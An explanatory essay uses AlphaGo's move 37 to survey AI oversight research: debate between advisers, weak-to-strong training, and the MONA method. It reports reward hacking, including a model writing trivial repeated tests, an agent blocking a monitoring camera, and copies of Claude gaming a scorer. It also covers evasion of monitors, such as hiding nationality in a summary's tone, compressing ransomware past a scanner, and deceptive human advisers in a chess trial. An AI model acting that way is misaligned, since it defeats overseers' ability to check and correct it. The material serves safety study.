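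Using a second copy of a program as a critic works only if both copies play well enough, and copies share the same blind spots. In the fourth game, a second copy of AlphaGo would have started from the same estimate of a 70% chance of winning and might have found nothing to object to. Two copies of KataGo would probably agree that a ring of stones was safe while an opponent was surrounding it. The adversaries that beat KataGo show that a critic trained to find refutations can do better than a copy, but that training costs money and can miss weaknesses.

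### Why move 37 is a hard case for debate

According to Wu, move 37 involved no critical tactics and its value lay in the next 50 to 100 moves, so a critic would have had no quick capture to show the judge. The critic could have raised the textbook objection that White gains three points of territory with each stone along the fourth line. The defender could have replied that Black's strength towards the centre was worth more. Both statements are reasonable, and choosing between them requires the whole-board judgement that the professionals in Seoul lacked.

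The debaters could instead play on until the judge could count the territory. But the result would then depend on every move in the sequence, not only on move 37, and small errors would add up. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* found that from 2014 to 2020, each move by a Korean professional lowered the player's chance of winning by an average of 3.5 percentage points compared with a strong program's choice. Programs err far less, but the difference between move 37 and the best alternatives was close to zero, so even tiny errors later in the sequence could decide the debate.

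A debate could still have helped the judge. An overseer deciding whether to allow move 37 only needed to know that it wasn't a serious mistake, not that it was the best move. Suppose that, of a program's strange-looking moves, 80% are sound, 10% lose to a short refutation and 10% are slow mistakes with no short refutation. Suppose also that a critic finds 95% of the short refutations but none of the slow mistakes. If the critic finds nothing wrong with a move, the chance that the move is a mistake falls from 20% to about 12%. In this invented example, nearly all the remaining risk comes from slow mistakes, which resemble move 37 in having no tactics to check.

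### Explanations in words

The defender could also explain the move in words. Wu doubts that a practical explanation of move 37 exists, and warns that an attempt at one might satisfy people's curiosity without helping them. Fan Hui's remark that the stone joined Black's scattered stones into a network is vivid, but a player couldn't use it to decide when another fifth-line shoulder hit would work.

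*Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) presents LoGos, a language model trained to recommend Go moves and explain them. In one position it recommended a move that a Go player would normally describe as cutting Black's stones apart and punishing Black for overreaching. LoGos's explanation was that the move neutralized Black's attack and created "a solid base for our side in the lower right". The researchers considered this not wrong, but not very informative. A judge who read it would learn almost nothing about whether the move was good.

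The researchers did not reward LoGos for using Go terms correctly, because no language model at the time understood the terms well enough to grade it. Training LoGos to explain better would require a judge who already had some of the understanding that the explanations were supposed to provide. This difficulty affects oversight generally.

*Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* notes earlier findings that Go language models can recommend suitable moves while misusing terms and giving inaccurate reasons. Its own test used a version of LoGos and included atari, which are moves that threaten to capture on the next turn. The model could generally identify clearly inferior moves when its predicted win rates showed a clear preference, but it struggled to assess the strategic value of an atari. An overseer who judged moves by the quality of their explanations would therefore reject some good moves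 and approve some bad ones.

Accurate information inside a network doesn't always affect what the program does. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* also describes research on a program for the board game Hex. The program's network encoded which locations no longer mattered strategically, but the program still played in them. Shah and colleagues hope that interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, will eventually let people test whether an explanation matches a model's actual reasoning, but in 2025 they considered the field too immature for this.

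### Honest and deceptive chess advisers

A judge may not know which adviser is honest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) proposes studying this with chess players who receive advice from programs, some designed to help them and others to make them lose. The paper adds that even a helpful program might need to recommend moves that look strong as well as being strong, because perfect play sometimes looks weird to people. A professional who was advised to play move 37 in 2016 could easily have concluded that an honest adviser was trying to make them lose.

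Yudkowsky later suggested a test with human advisers, and volunteers played two games. In each game, a weak player with three stronger players as advisers faced a chess program. One adviser was honest, and two secretly wanted the player to lose. All three argued for their moves in an online chat.

The player won the first game but afterwards thought there was a 70% chance that one of the deceivers had been the honest adviser. The deceivers had recommended mostly good moves in the first half to earn trust, and one of them talked the player out of a queen move that the honest adviser had wrongly recommended. Later, the honest adviser suggested pushing a pawn to simplify into a winning endgame, but the push looked like a suspicious sacrifice, so the player chose another move.

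The second player was new to chess and lost. The deciding mistake was capturing a rook with a knight, which let the program take the player's queen on the next move. The honest adviser had insisted that the capture was a horrible blunder, and a single move was enough to prove it. But a short refutation helps only if the judge has time to look at it, and the player, who was running out of time, captured the rook at once.

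The skill gap between player and advisers was larger in the second game. The advisers could rarely discuss lines longer than a move or two with a beginner, so they argued about general strategy, where the honest adviser found it harder to justify good advice. One of the deceivers from the first game said that after recommending a move that was bad only for general strategic reasons, a deceiver couldn't back down, because nobody could produce a specific refutation and a truly honest adviser wouldn't give way to players known to be dishonest. Honest and deceptive advisers would therefore both stand by such moves, so a judge couldn't have used an adviser's persistence to tell whether a move like move 37 was sound.

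The organizer arranged only two games, which is far too few to estimate how often honest advice wins. Confusion about chess notation also hurt the second player, though some people who discussed the game thought this was realistic because overseers will sometimes be confused about the basics too.

### How much debate helps weaker judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on a much larger scale, using questions whose answers the researchers knew. In the study, 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing answers, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For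 comparison, other participants questioned a single copy, which argued for the right answer in some sessions and the wrong one in others.

| Help given to human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A debate, then a weighted vote among several judges | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The debate raised the judges' accuracy by 16 percentage points, to about 58%, while guessing between the two answers would give 50%. The judges started below 50% because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic, and debate corrected many of these beliefs. The final accuracy is a weak signal about any one answer, though voting made it stronger. Accuracy also rose on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change wasn't statistically significant.

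Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop fell just short of statistical significance. Carro and colleagues also let panels of judges discuss their answers. When the judges on a panel were similar, those in the minority changed their answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When the judges were more varied, the opposite was true.

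*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. Stronger models solved programming problems and abstract grid puzzles, and weaker models judged whether each solution was correct. A critic was free to agree or disagree with the solution. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge couldn't do well by approving everything. Adding the critic improved this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

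In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarize its criticism instead of checking it. The pattern is plausible but comes from only five pairings.

Gemini 3 Flash benefited from a critic's help as a judge even though it solved only 12.5% of the grid puzzles by itself, compared with 62.5% for the model it was judging. The critic could point to a grid that a proposed rule didn't fit, much as a critic of a computer program could name an input on which the program fails. Checking that example is far easier than finding a solution. The first criticism provided almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

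A critic with better judgement than AlphaGo could have offered this sort of evidence about AlphaGo's reply to the wedge, by showing how White's next moves would work. The textbook objection to move 37 gives the judge nothing comparable to check. Elasky and colleagues say they don't know whether their result extends to tasks where the answer can't be tested mechanically.

The size of the gap in ability also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) estimates how often oversight succeeds in four games when the overseen system is 400 Elo points stronger than the overseer. In ordinary play, the stronger side would win about ten games in eleven with that advantage. The calculation allows for a chain of overseers, each supervising a slightly stronger system.

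| Game | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but it still fails nearly half the time, and all the estimated rates fall as the overseen systems become stronger. AlphaGo Zero was rated more than 1,200 points above any human player. Go ratings use a different scale from the table, so the table can't be used to estimate a success rate for Go, but the gap between AlphaGo Zero and human players is clearly large.

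### Training on a weaker judge's verdicts

A judge's mistakes matter more when developers use the verdicts for training, because the system may copy the mistakes or learn to exploit them. OpenAI studied copying in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). The researchers asked a weak model to label examples, trained a stronger model on those labels, and measured how much of the stronger model's ability survived the bad teaching. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

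PGR = (student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

Each term is a score on the same test. If the weak model solves 20% of the problems, and the student solves 60% after training on correct answers but 36% after training on the weak model's answers, the PGR is 16/40, or 40%. A student that only copied its teacher would also solve 20% and have a PGR of zero.

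One test used chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best first move. When the teacher was only slightly weaker than the student, the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40%. With the weakest teachers it was close to zero, and for any given teacher it fell as the student became larger. On language tasks, PGR rose with student size, and the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. The paper doesn't establish why chess was different. One plausible reason is that the models had already learned a lot about language from human writing, so the weak labels only had to bring out what they knew.

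Two changes to the training helped. In the chess puzzles, the researchers used bootstrapping, in which a weak model teaches a slightly stronger one, which then teaches a stronger one still. This recovered more of the gap than teaching the strongest model directly. For language tasks, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when these contradicted the teacher. With the weakest teachers, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. A Go program trained this way on professionals' verdicts might keep rating move 37 highly despite their labels, but it might also keep wrongly rating a surrounded ring of stones as safe.

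AI systems have since found much better training methods, at least for one small test. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported that two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a PGR of 23%. Copies of the company's Claude model then worked for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 97%. The student had about four billion parameters and the teacher half a billion, both tiny by current standards. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the copies had access to a server that scored their attempts, and the improvement vanished when Anthropic tried the method in production. Anthropic also found that the copies reward hacked in ways it hadn't anticipated. Computing a PGR requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for a system whose work no one can grade.

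The danger of exploitation is clearest in reinforcement learning when the reward is the judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. When the judge worked alone, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

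In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. If the judge gave the solver a reward of *r*, between zero and one, the critic received 1 − *r*.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by only two points, closing 45% of the gap to the result with correct answers. It helped more by keeping accuracy near the peak as training continued. Developers who have no correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they don't know when to stop training.

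The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, its criticisms kept getting longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing criticisms that exceeded a word limit, which they set at 150 or lower. They acknowledge that such a limit also cuts off good arguments that need more words. A critic or defender could list the hundred moves after move 37 in 150 words, but not also explain why each player should choose them.

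### What Go players learned from programs

One can try to improve the judge's own skill instead of helping with each verdict. Professional Go players are a good test case because they had strong reasons to learn from AlphaGo and millions of their moves are on record. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed these records in two studies.

The earlier paper, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, defines the human–AI gap as how much a person's move lowers the chance of winning compared with a program's choice. The researchers calculated this gap for 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and compared it across three periods.

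- **Before March 2016**, professionals had no superhuman program to learn from.
- **From March 2016 to October 2017**, they could study AlphaGo's games but not its analysis. The gap hardly changed.
- **After October 2017**, they could run open programs such as Leela Zero on their own computers. The gap shrank markedly over the first 50 moves of a game, and not at all between moves 51 and 140.

Professionals doing military service, who couldn't use the programs, did not improve. This makes it more likely that access to the programs caused the improvement, rather than some general change in professional play.

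The researchers credit access to the programs' reasoning, but the programs showed players the continuations they predicted and a win probability for each alternative, with no reasons in words. Players could also try a move and immediately see how much it weakened their position. Wu suspects this rapid, consistent feedback helped professionals more than any particular strategic idea, but the study can't separate the two.

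The later study, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, covers 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021. Their quality, as assessed by KataGo, barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Players also began to depart from all previously recorded games at an earlier move. Before strong programs arrived, that move scored 0.61 points lower on the study's quality index than other moves. Afterwards the gap shrank to 0.09 points, so these new moves were still slightly worse on average.

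Memorizing the programs' moves can't explain all of the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves after the 20th also improved, although by then 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before. So did replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. The professionals had evidently learned something they could apply to unfamiliar positions.

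Both studies use a program to grade the players, so a player who adopted one of the program's misjudgements would appear to have improved. This is unlikely to matter much in ordinary openings, where programs are strongest. Move 37 falls within the first 50 moves, where professionals learned most, but they needed more than a year and a half and a program they could query. Everyone in Seoul saw only the move, without that time or such a program.

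### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go professionals chose for themselves what to study. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead tried to find particular ideas inside AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess, and teach them to four leading grandmasters. The paper, an earlier version of the chess study that calls move 37 exceptionally strong, cites the move as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

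The researchers first looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that were stronger along the lines of play AlphaZero chose than along those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a concept. Next, they kept only the concepts that AlphaZero's games expressed better than human games did. Finally, they checked that another network could learn each concept from examples, assuming that a concept no network could learn would be a poor choice for people.

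Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no explanation in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
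| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, but each percentage is based on only 12 or 16 puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's improvement amounts to one extra correct answer. No comparison group solved both sets without studying AlphaZero's moves, and the second set might have been easier. The scores could also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

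In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn advance, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's position enough that White could later give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever and explained what it achieved. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

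Another concept involved giving up material for space. The grandmaster who studied it found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed AlphaZero's move in a different puzzle afterwards. In the second puzzle, the grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because Black could reply by holding on to the extra material. AlphaZero's calculations continued past that reply, to positions where Black's rook was badly placed. As with move 37, the difficulty was judging the value of a position several moves later.

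Been Kim, one of the researchers, made a broader case for this kind of teaching in a talk the same year, *Alignment and Interpretability* (Kim, 2023). Kim places move 37 among the things that machines know and people don't, and expects dangerous surprises to come from there too. People who want to understand a machine therefore have to learn new concepts, just as someone who wants to understand the Korean word *jeong*, an affection that grows slowly and isn't quite love, has to learn a good deal about Korean culture.

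Kim contrasts this with methods that explain machines entirely in terms people already have. Some of these methods highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led a network to its answer. When Kim and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned settings with random ones, its answers became meaningless, but the highlighted pictures looked virtually the same. An explanation can therefore seem convincing to a judge without having anything to do with how the network reached its answer.

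Move 37 supports Kim's argument only in part. Kim says that people may be able to explain the move in retrospect, with pages of detail, but don't know how to generalize it. Wu thinks that professionals who have practised with strong programs may now have a different feel for such positions. Neither view has been tested directly. Researchers could show professionals new positions, ask where a fifth-line shoulder hit would work, and compare their answers with KataGo's, much as Schut and colleagues did for chess.

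Kim also explains why the approach will be harder outside games. Chess has ratings that show whether the machine is better than people, tournaments that identify the best human players to teach, and puzzles that test what they learned. In medicine, even good doctors disagree about who is right. Teaching is also slow, since the coaches of top grandmasters can spend weeks, months or sometimes years on a single new idea. Kim thinks some machine knowledge may be impossible for people to grasp and that researchers will have to choose which parts to learn. An audience member pointed out that the parts left out might still contain something essential for safety, and asked why researchers shouldn't restrict what machines know instead of expanding what people know. Kim replied that the two will never coincide, since even two people from the same country don't share all their concepts.

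## Should AI be trained only towards actions its overseers can follow?

When an AI system earns a high score with a strategy nobody understands, the strategy may be a good one that people had never found, or a bad one that scored well because the reward didn't fully match what the designers wanted (a misspecified reward). *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, warns that people may not notice such a strategy, or may notice it but be unable to tell which kind it is.

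Debate and the other aids to judgement are meant to bring the overseer's understanding closer to the system's. MONA instead trains the system only towards actions whose value the overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Amplified oversight widens that area, and MONA keeps the system inside it. They take AlphaGo as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning will not by itself keep a system to strategies experts understand.

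### Discoveries and exploits

In Go, the reward was exactly what DeepMind wanted, so any winning strategy that nobody understood was a discovery. AlphaGo could still make mistakes, as it did at move 79 of the fourth game, but more training on an exact reward tends to remove them. With a misspecified reward, more training can make the behaviour worse, because the system gets better at earning reward for the wrong things. Even in Go, the reward is exact only once people agree on the rules, as the dispute over KataGo's early passes shows.

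Few other tasks have such a clear goal. In the video game StarCraft, people who say they want a program to win may silently assume that it won't issue commands faster than a human hand could. Dharna and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that is rewarded for reducing visible clutter and learns to hide things under tables. Chatbots are often rewarded according to human ratings. People tend to rate agreeable answers highly, so training can produce a model that tells users what they want to hear.

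All of these would be reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two forms. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. Multi-step reward hacking requires a combination of at least two actions, as when an agent disables a check and then does what the check would have caught. Multi-step hacking is usually harder to detect, because there are many more sequences of actions than single actions and an early action can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

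Developers mostly deal with reward hacking by changing the reward after they notice the bad behaviour, which works only if someone notices. Another common precaution penalizes a system for moving away from the behaviour it started with, which for a language model is roughly an imitation of human writing. In the standard form, the penalty for always choosing an action that the starting model gave probability *p* is −ln *p*. This is about 9.2 for an action with move 37's probability of one in ten thousand, and 1.4 for an action with a probability of 25%. A blunder that people avoid just as consistently as move 37 would get the same penalty, so the penalty discourages both discoveries and exploits.

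The problem also appears in systems newer than those of early 2025. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapts a set of small grid worlds, built in 2017 for testing AI safety, so that language models can act in them through text. Training directly on the reward reliably raised the visible score but failed to improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made that measure worse.

### The two objectives

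Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward for the next action, and so on to the end of the task. The discount γ is a number between zero and one that can make later rewards count for less. In Go, every reward before the end of the game is zero, so the value of a 37th move comes entirely from the final reward. Training can reinforce an early action because of later rewards, even if nobody can say how the action helped.

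MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It replaces all the later terms with a single number and favours the action with the highest value of

r₀ + A

where A is the overseer's approval, an estimate made in advance of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because later rewards no longer affect the choice. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead. A system trained this way can still carry out long plans, but its foresight has to come from the overseer.

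The approval can come from a person's rating, a written rule or a model trained on people's judgements. It can also come from a research project lasting weeks, since training doesn't have to happen in real time. The agent may explain its action before the overseer decides, though this gives it more chances to mislead. The main restriction is that the overseer must not look at what the action led to.

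Farquhar and colleagues show how this changes the agent's incentives by tracing which events can affect its objective. Under ordinary training, the current action can influence every later situation and reward, and these all affect the sum of rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval, so it gains nothing by preparing a later exploit, even if it could work out how.

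### A familiar plan and a strange one

Suppose a shop trains an AI to run its deliveries and rewards it for each parcel logged as delivered on time. The AI could follow a familiar plan, which starts by adding a second van, or a strange one, which starts by rewriting the software that assigns parcels to vans and logs deliveries, for reasons the shop's manager can't follow. Neither first step earns any reward on the day it's taken, and the discount factor γ is one.

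| | Familiar plan | Strange plan |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | 0 | 0 |
| Manager's advance approval | 6 | 2 |
| Later measured reward | 6 | 10 |
| Total under ordinary training | 6 | 10 |
| Total under MONA | 6 | 2 |
| True value to the shop | 6 | 10 or −50 |

The strange plan's true value is 10 if the new software has found better routes. It is −50 if the software logs parcels as delivered when they leave the shop, because customers will eventually stop ordering. The measured reward is 10 either way, so further training on that reward won't show which case is real.

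An AI trained the ordinary way picks the strange plan, and one trained with MONA picks the familiar plan. Picking the familiar plan gives up four units of value if the strange plan is a discovery, but avoids a loss of 56 if it is an exploit. With these numbers, the familiar plan is better on average whenever the chance of an exploit is above one in fifteen, or about 7%. In Go that chance is zero, so ordinary training is better.

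MONA doesn't detect the exploit in this example. The manager never suspects the log, but sees no reason to rewrite the software. If the manager had found the rewrite persuasive and given it an approval of 12, MONA would have picked the strange plan too.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tried this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, using 649 simple programming problems for training and 500 for evaluation. On each problem the model took two steps. First it wrote ten tests, each giving an input and the output a correct program should produce. Then it wrote a program and received a reward based on the share of its own tests that the program passed.

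A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests. It checked whether the inputs were valid and the expected outputs correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the reward was misspecified. To measure real performance, the researchers kept a separate set of ten to twenty good tests for each problem and never used them for reward.

Both training methods used the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it. Under MONA, only the grade for the tests reinforced them, so that grade stood in for the overseer's approval.

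For the first 300 to 400 training steps, both versions became better programmers. By about step 500, the ordinary version was hacking its reward. When asked for a program that sorts a list of numbers, it wrote one test with the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeated it ten times. Because that list is already sorted, a program that returned it unchanged passed every time. Each test was valid and correct, so the grader accepted them, and a small penalty on long programs made this program slightly more rewarding than one that sorted. Later in training, the ordinary version settled on repeating a single test and returning a fixed answer. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list.

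The researchers repeated the training ten times with each method. The ordinary version finished with the higher measured reward but did much worse on the held-out tests, so a developer who saw only the measured reward would have chosen the wrong model. In the other two settings, an agent could smuggle forbidden information into a loan decision or block a camera that was monitoring it. Ordinary training again produced multi-step exploits in these settings, and MONA did not.

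Farquhar and colleagues designed these settings to bring out reward hacking. Gemini was already good at the programming problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected its learning in subtle ways. More importantly, every strange strategy that earned a high reward in the three settings was an exploit. None was both unfamiliar and good, like move 37, so the experiments show what MONA can prevent but don't measure how much performance would be lost if it also prevented good strategies.

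### What the method gives up

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" to reach with MONA, because the move's foresight surprised people. An overseer who reacted as Fan Hui first did would have given the move low approval, and training would have steered the program away from it.

Giving up that one move would hardly have weakened AlphaGo, but giving up all such moves would have weakened it much more. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver describes self-play as millions of tiny discoveries, each building on earlier ones. If every discovery had needed to look good to a professional beforehand, the program would have missed many of the small advantages that made it stronger than professionals.

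MONA still allows some improvement on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of letting an expert finish the task after the agent's action, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert from every position. At each step, it chooses the action that would be best if the expert then took over, whereas imitation can only match the expert. They also prove that MONA finds a perfect strategy if the approval reflects perfect play after the agent's action. Both proofs assume exact approval, which no human overseer would give.

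The second proof suggests another way to reach move 37. KataGo would approve the move in advance, so an agent trained on KataGo's approval could learn to play it. The agent would also learn KataGo's mistakes, such as misjudging surrounded rings.

Developers can also combine the two objectives by letting the agent optimize rewards a few steps ahead and relying on approval for everything after that. In the camera setting, an agent with a longer horizon was more likely to find the exploit, but it was also less affected by random errors that the researchers added to the approval. Even with large errors, some middle horizon gave good performance without hacking. The researchers could find that horizon because they knew what the exploit was and how many steps it took. Developers facing an unknown exploit would have to guess, and the safe guess is a short horizon.

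Farquhar and colleagues see a trade-off between a system's ability to excel in new ways and how strong the evidence is that its actions are beneficial. In January 2025 they recommended against training the systems of the time with MONA, because those systems were fairly weak, people used them for low-stakes work, and developers could probably detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. The advice depends on these conditions, which change as systems become more capable and take on work that is harder to check.

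They made an exception for cases where even rare, hidden failures would be intolerable and nobody fully trusts the monitor. In one example, an agent trained to make money starts sending ransomware, and a scanner detects it. If developers penalize the agent in ordinary training whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the malicious code so that the scanner misses it. They compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no reward unless the overseer saw a reason to approve of it.

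### Gaming the approval

MONA does not prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, a model could write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output without solving the problem. A chatbot could still flatter its users. The agent also still has an incentive to make an action look better to the overseer than it is, and a model trained on a weaker judge's approval can learn to do this.

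Farquhar and colleagues answer that single steps are usually easier to judge than long sequences, and that developers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. This helps when a large action has parts a person can check one at a time. It helps less with an action like move 37, which was already a single step and whose benefit came much later in the game.

The exploits can return if overseers base their approval on how actions turn out. In the loan setting, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. In one test, they based the approval for each summary on how well a fixed copy of the model decided from it. The agent learned to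 convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more or less favourably, and the copy's decisions followed the tone.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore rank ways of setting approval by how much they depend on outcomes, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
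| Predicts whether it would help if the agent finished the task | The overseer must still see why it helps |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from an exploit |
| Finishes the task and uses the resulting reward | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing an exploit |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Prevents only exploits that the simulator can't reproduce |
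| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect that the second method will often be the right one, and they used it in their main experiments. But it has a weakness when overseers already know that the agent is strong. After AlphaGo won the first game, a professional could have approved move 37 by reasoning that AlphaGo probably had a use for it. That might have been a reasonable bet, but the professional would have been relying on AlphaGo's record without needing to understand the move. An overseer who approves actions for this reason no longer limits the agent to actions people can follow.

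Little research has tested approval from a realistic, imperfect overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) returned to the camera setting, where the agent should push one box into a hole but can double its reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two. In the data DeepMind released, the ordinary agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time. The MONA agent with ideal approval never did, and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with learned approval, calculated as the predicted chance of intended behaviour minus the predicted chance of hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

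Heath attributes the failures to too little training, which is plausible because the best run lasted 1,536 steps, while the original experiments ran for about a million. The lack of hacking is therefore weak evidence of safety, since an agent that rarely completes the task has usually not learned enough to cheat at it. The learned overseer was also trained on examples of the exploit. Real overseers may lack this advantage, because MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognize the exploit.

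### Does myopic training produce myopic agents?

A system trained on short-term rewards may still pursue long-term aims. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word or part of a word, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that an agent trained on short-term rewards might still learn to plan. During a task, a model could also pursue aims it picked up in earlier training, such as those of a character its developers tried to give it, even though MONA never rewards it for doing so.

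Farquhar and colleagues accept this. They say that MONA removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee anything about the resulting agent. An agent could still stumble into a long exploit if each step happened to look good to the overseer. They consider this much less dangerous than an agent searching for exploits, because undesirable plans in which every step looks good are hard to find by accident.

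One test in the camera setting shows that MONA can remove an exploit an agent has already learned. The agent always hacked its reward at the start of training, but with MONA it unlearned the hack and began to push in a single box. MONA therefore doesn't work only by keeping agents from ever trying the exploit. But this agent was a small network that knew only how to move boxes around a grid. A large language model might recognize that an overseer disapproves of a plan and wait until nobody is grading it, and this test could not have revealed that behavior.

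### Learning from results

Scientists would object that people need outcomes to discover truths nobody could have judged in advance. An experiment can vindicate an idea that every reviewer would have rejected, and an AI rewarded only for what looks promising beforehand can't learn from that result. Ordinary tasks raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. A person may not know whether an email to a supplier was well judged until the supplier replies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the email can depend on the reply, while under MONA the overseer has to predict the reply. For difficult work, these predictions could require a lot of resources or be beyond anyone's ability.

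The objection is strongest where the outcome is what people want and the agent can't tamper with the measurement. The result of a Go game meets both conditions, and so does a proof checked by a reliable program, if it proves the intended statement. In the programming experiment, though, the agent wrote the tests that measured its success, and in the delivery example it wrote the log. A measurement that the agent can influence in this way no longer tests its ideas independently, and rewarding the agent for a good score encourages it to change the measurement instead of the result.

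Overseers can also learn from outcomes between rounds of training and change which actions they approve. Few professionals in 2016 would have approved a shoulder hit on the fifth line before seeing it work. Many might approve one today, and a new program trained on their approval could learn to play it. But overseers who learn this way can be fooled. If the shop's manager had tried the new software once and believed its log, the manager would approve the same exploit in advance the next time.

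## Has AI produced scientific results that experts first took for errors?

Experiments have confirmed a few AI-generated ideas that an expert had dismissed, but clear cases are rare. The best two involve the same physicist, Mario Krenn, who writes programs that design quantum experiments. Twice he thought a design from his software had to be wrong, and both times it was sound. AI systems have since produced far more famous results, including disproofs of two old mathematical conjectures in 2026. Those results astonished mathematicians, who quickly agreed that they were right because a proof or a short calculation settled the matter.

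### The hope for a scientific move 37

In his March 2026 anniversary essay, Hassabis wrote that he knew from the moment AlphaGo won in Seoul that its technology was ready for scientific problems. He credited AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that writes and improves computer programs, with "its own Move 37 moment" for finding a new way to multiply matrices (grids of numbers). But he thought true invention would require an AI to create a game as deep and elegant as Go, not just find a new strategy in an existing game, as AlphaGo had.

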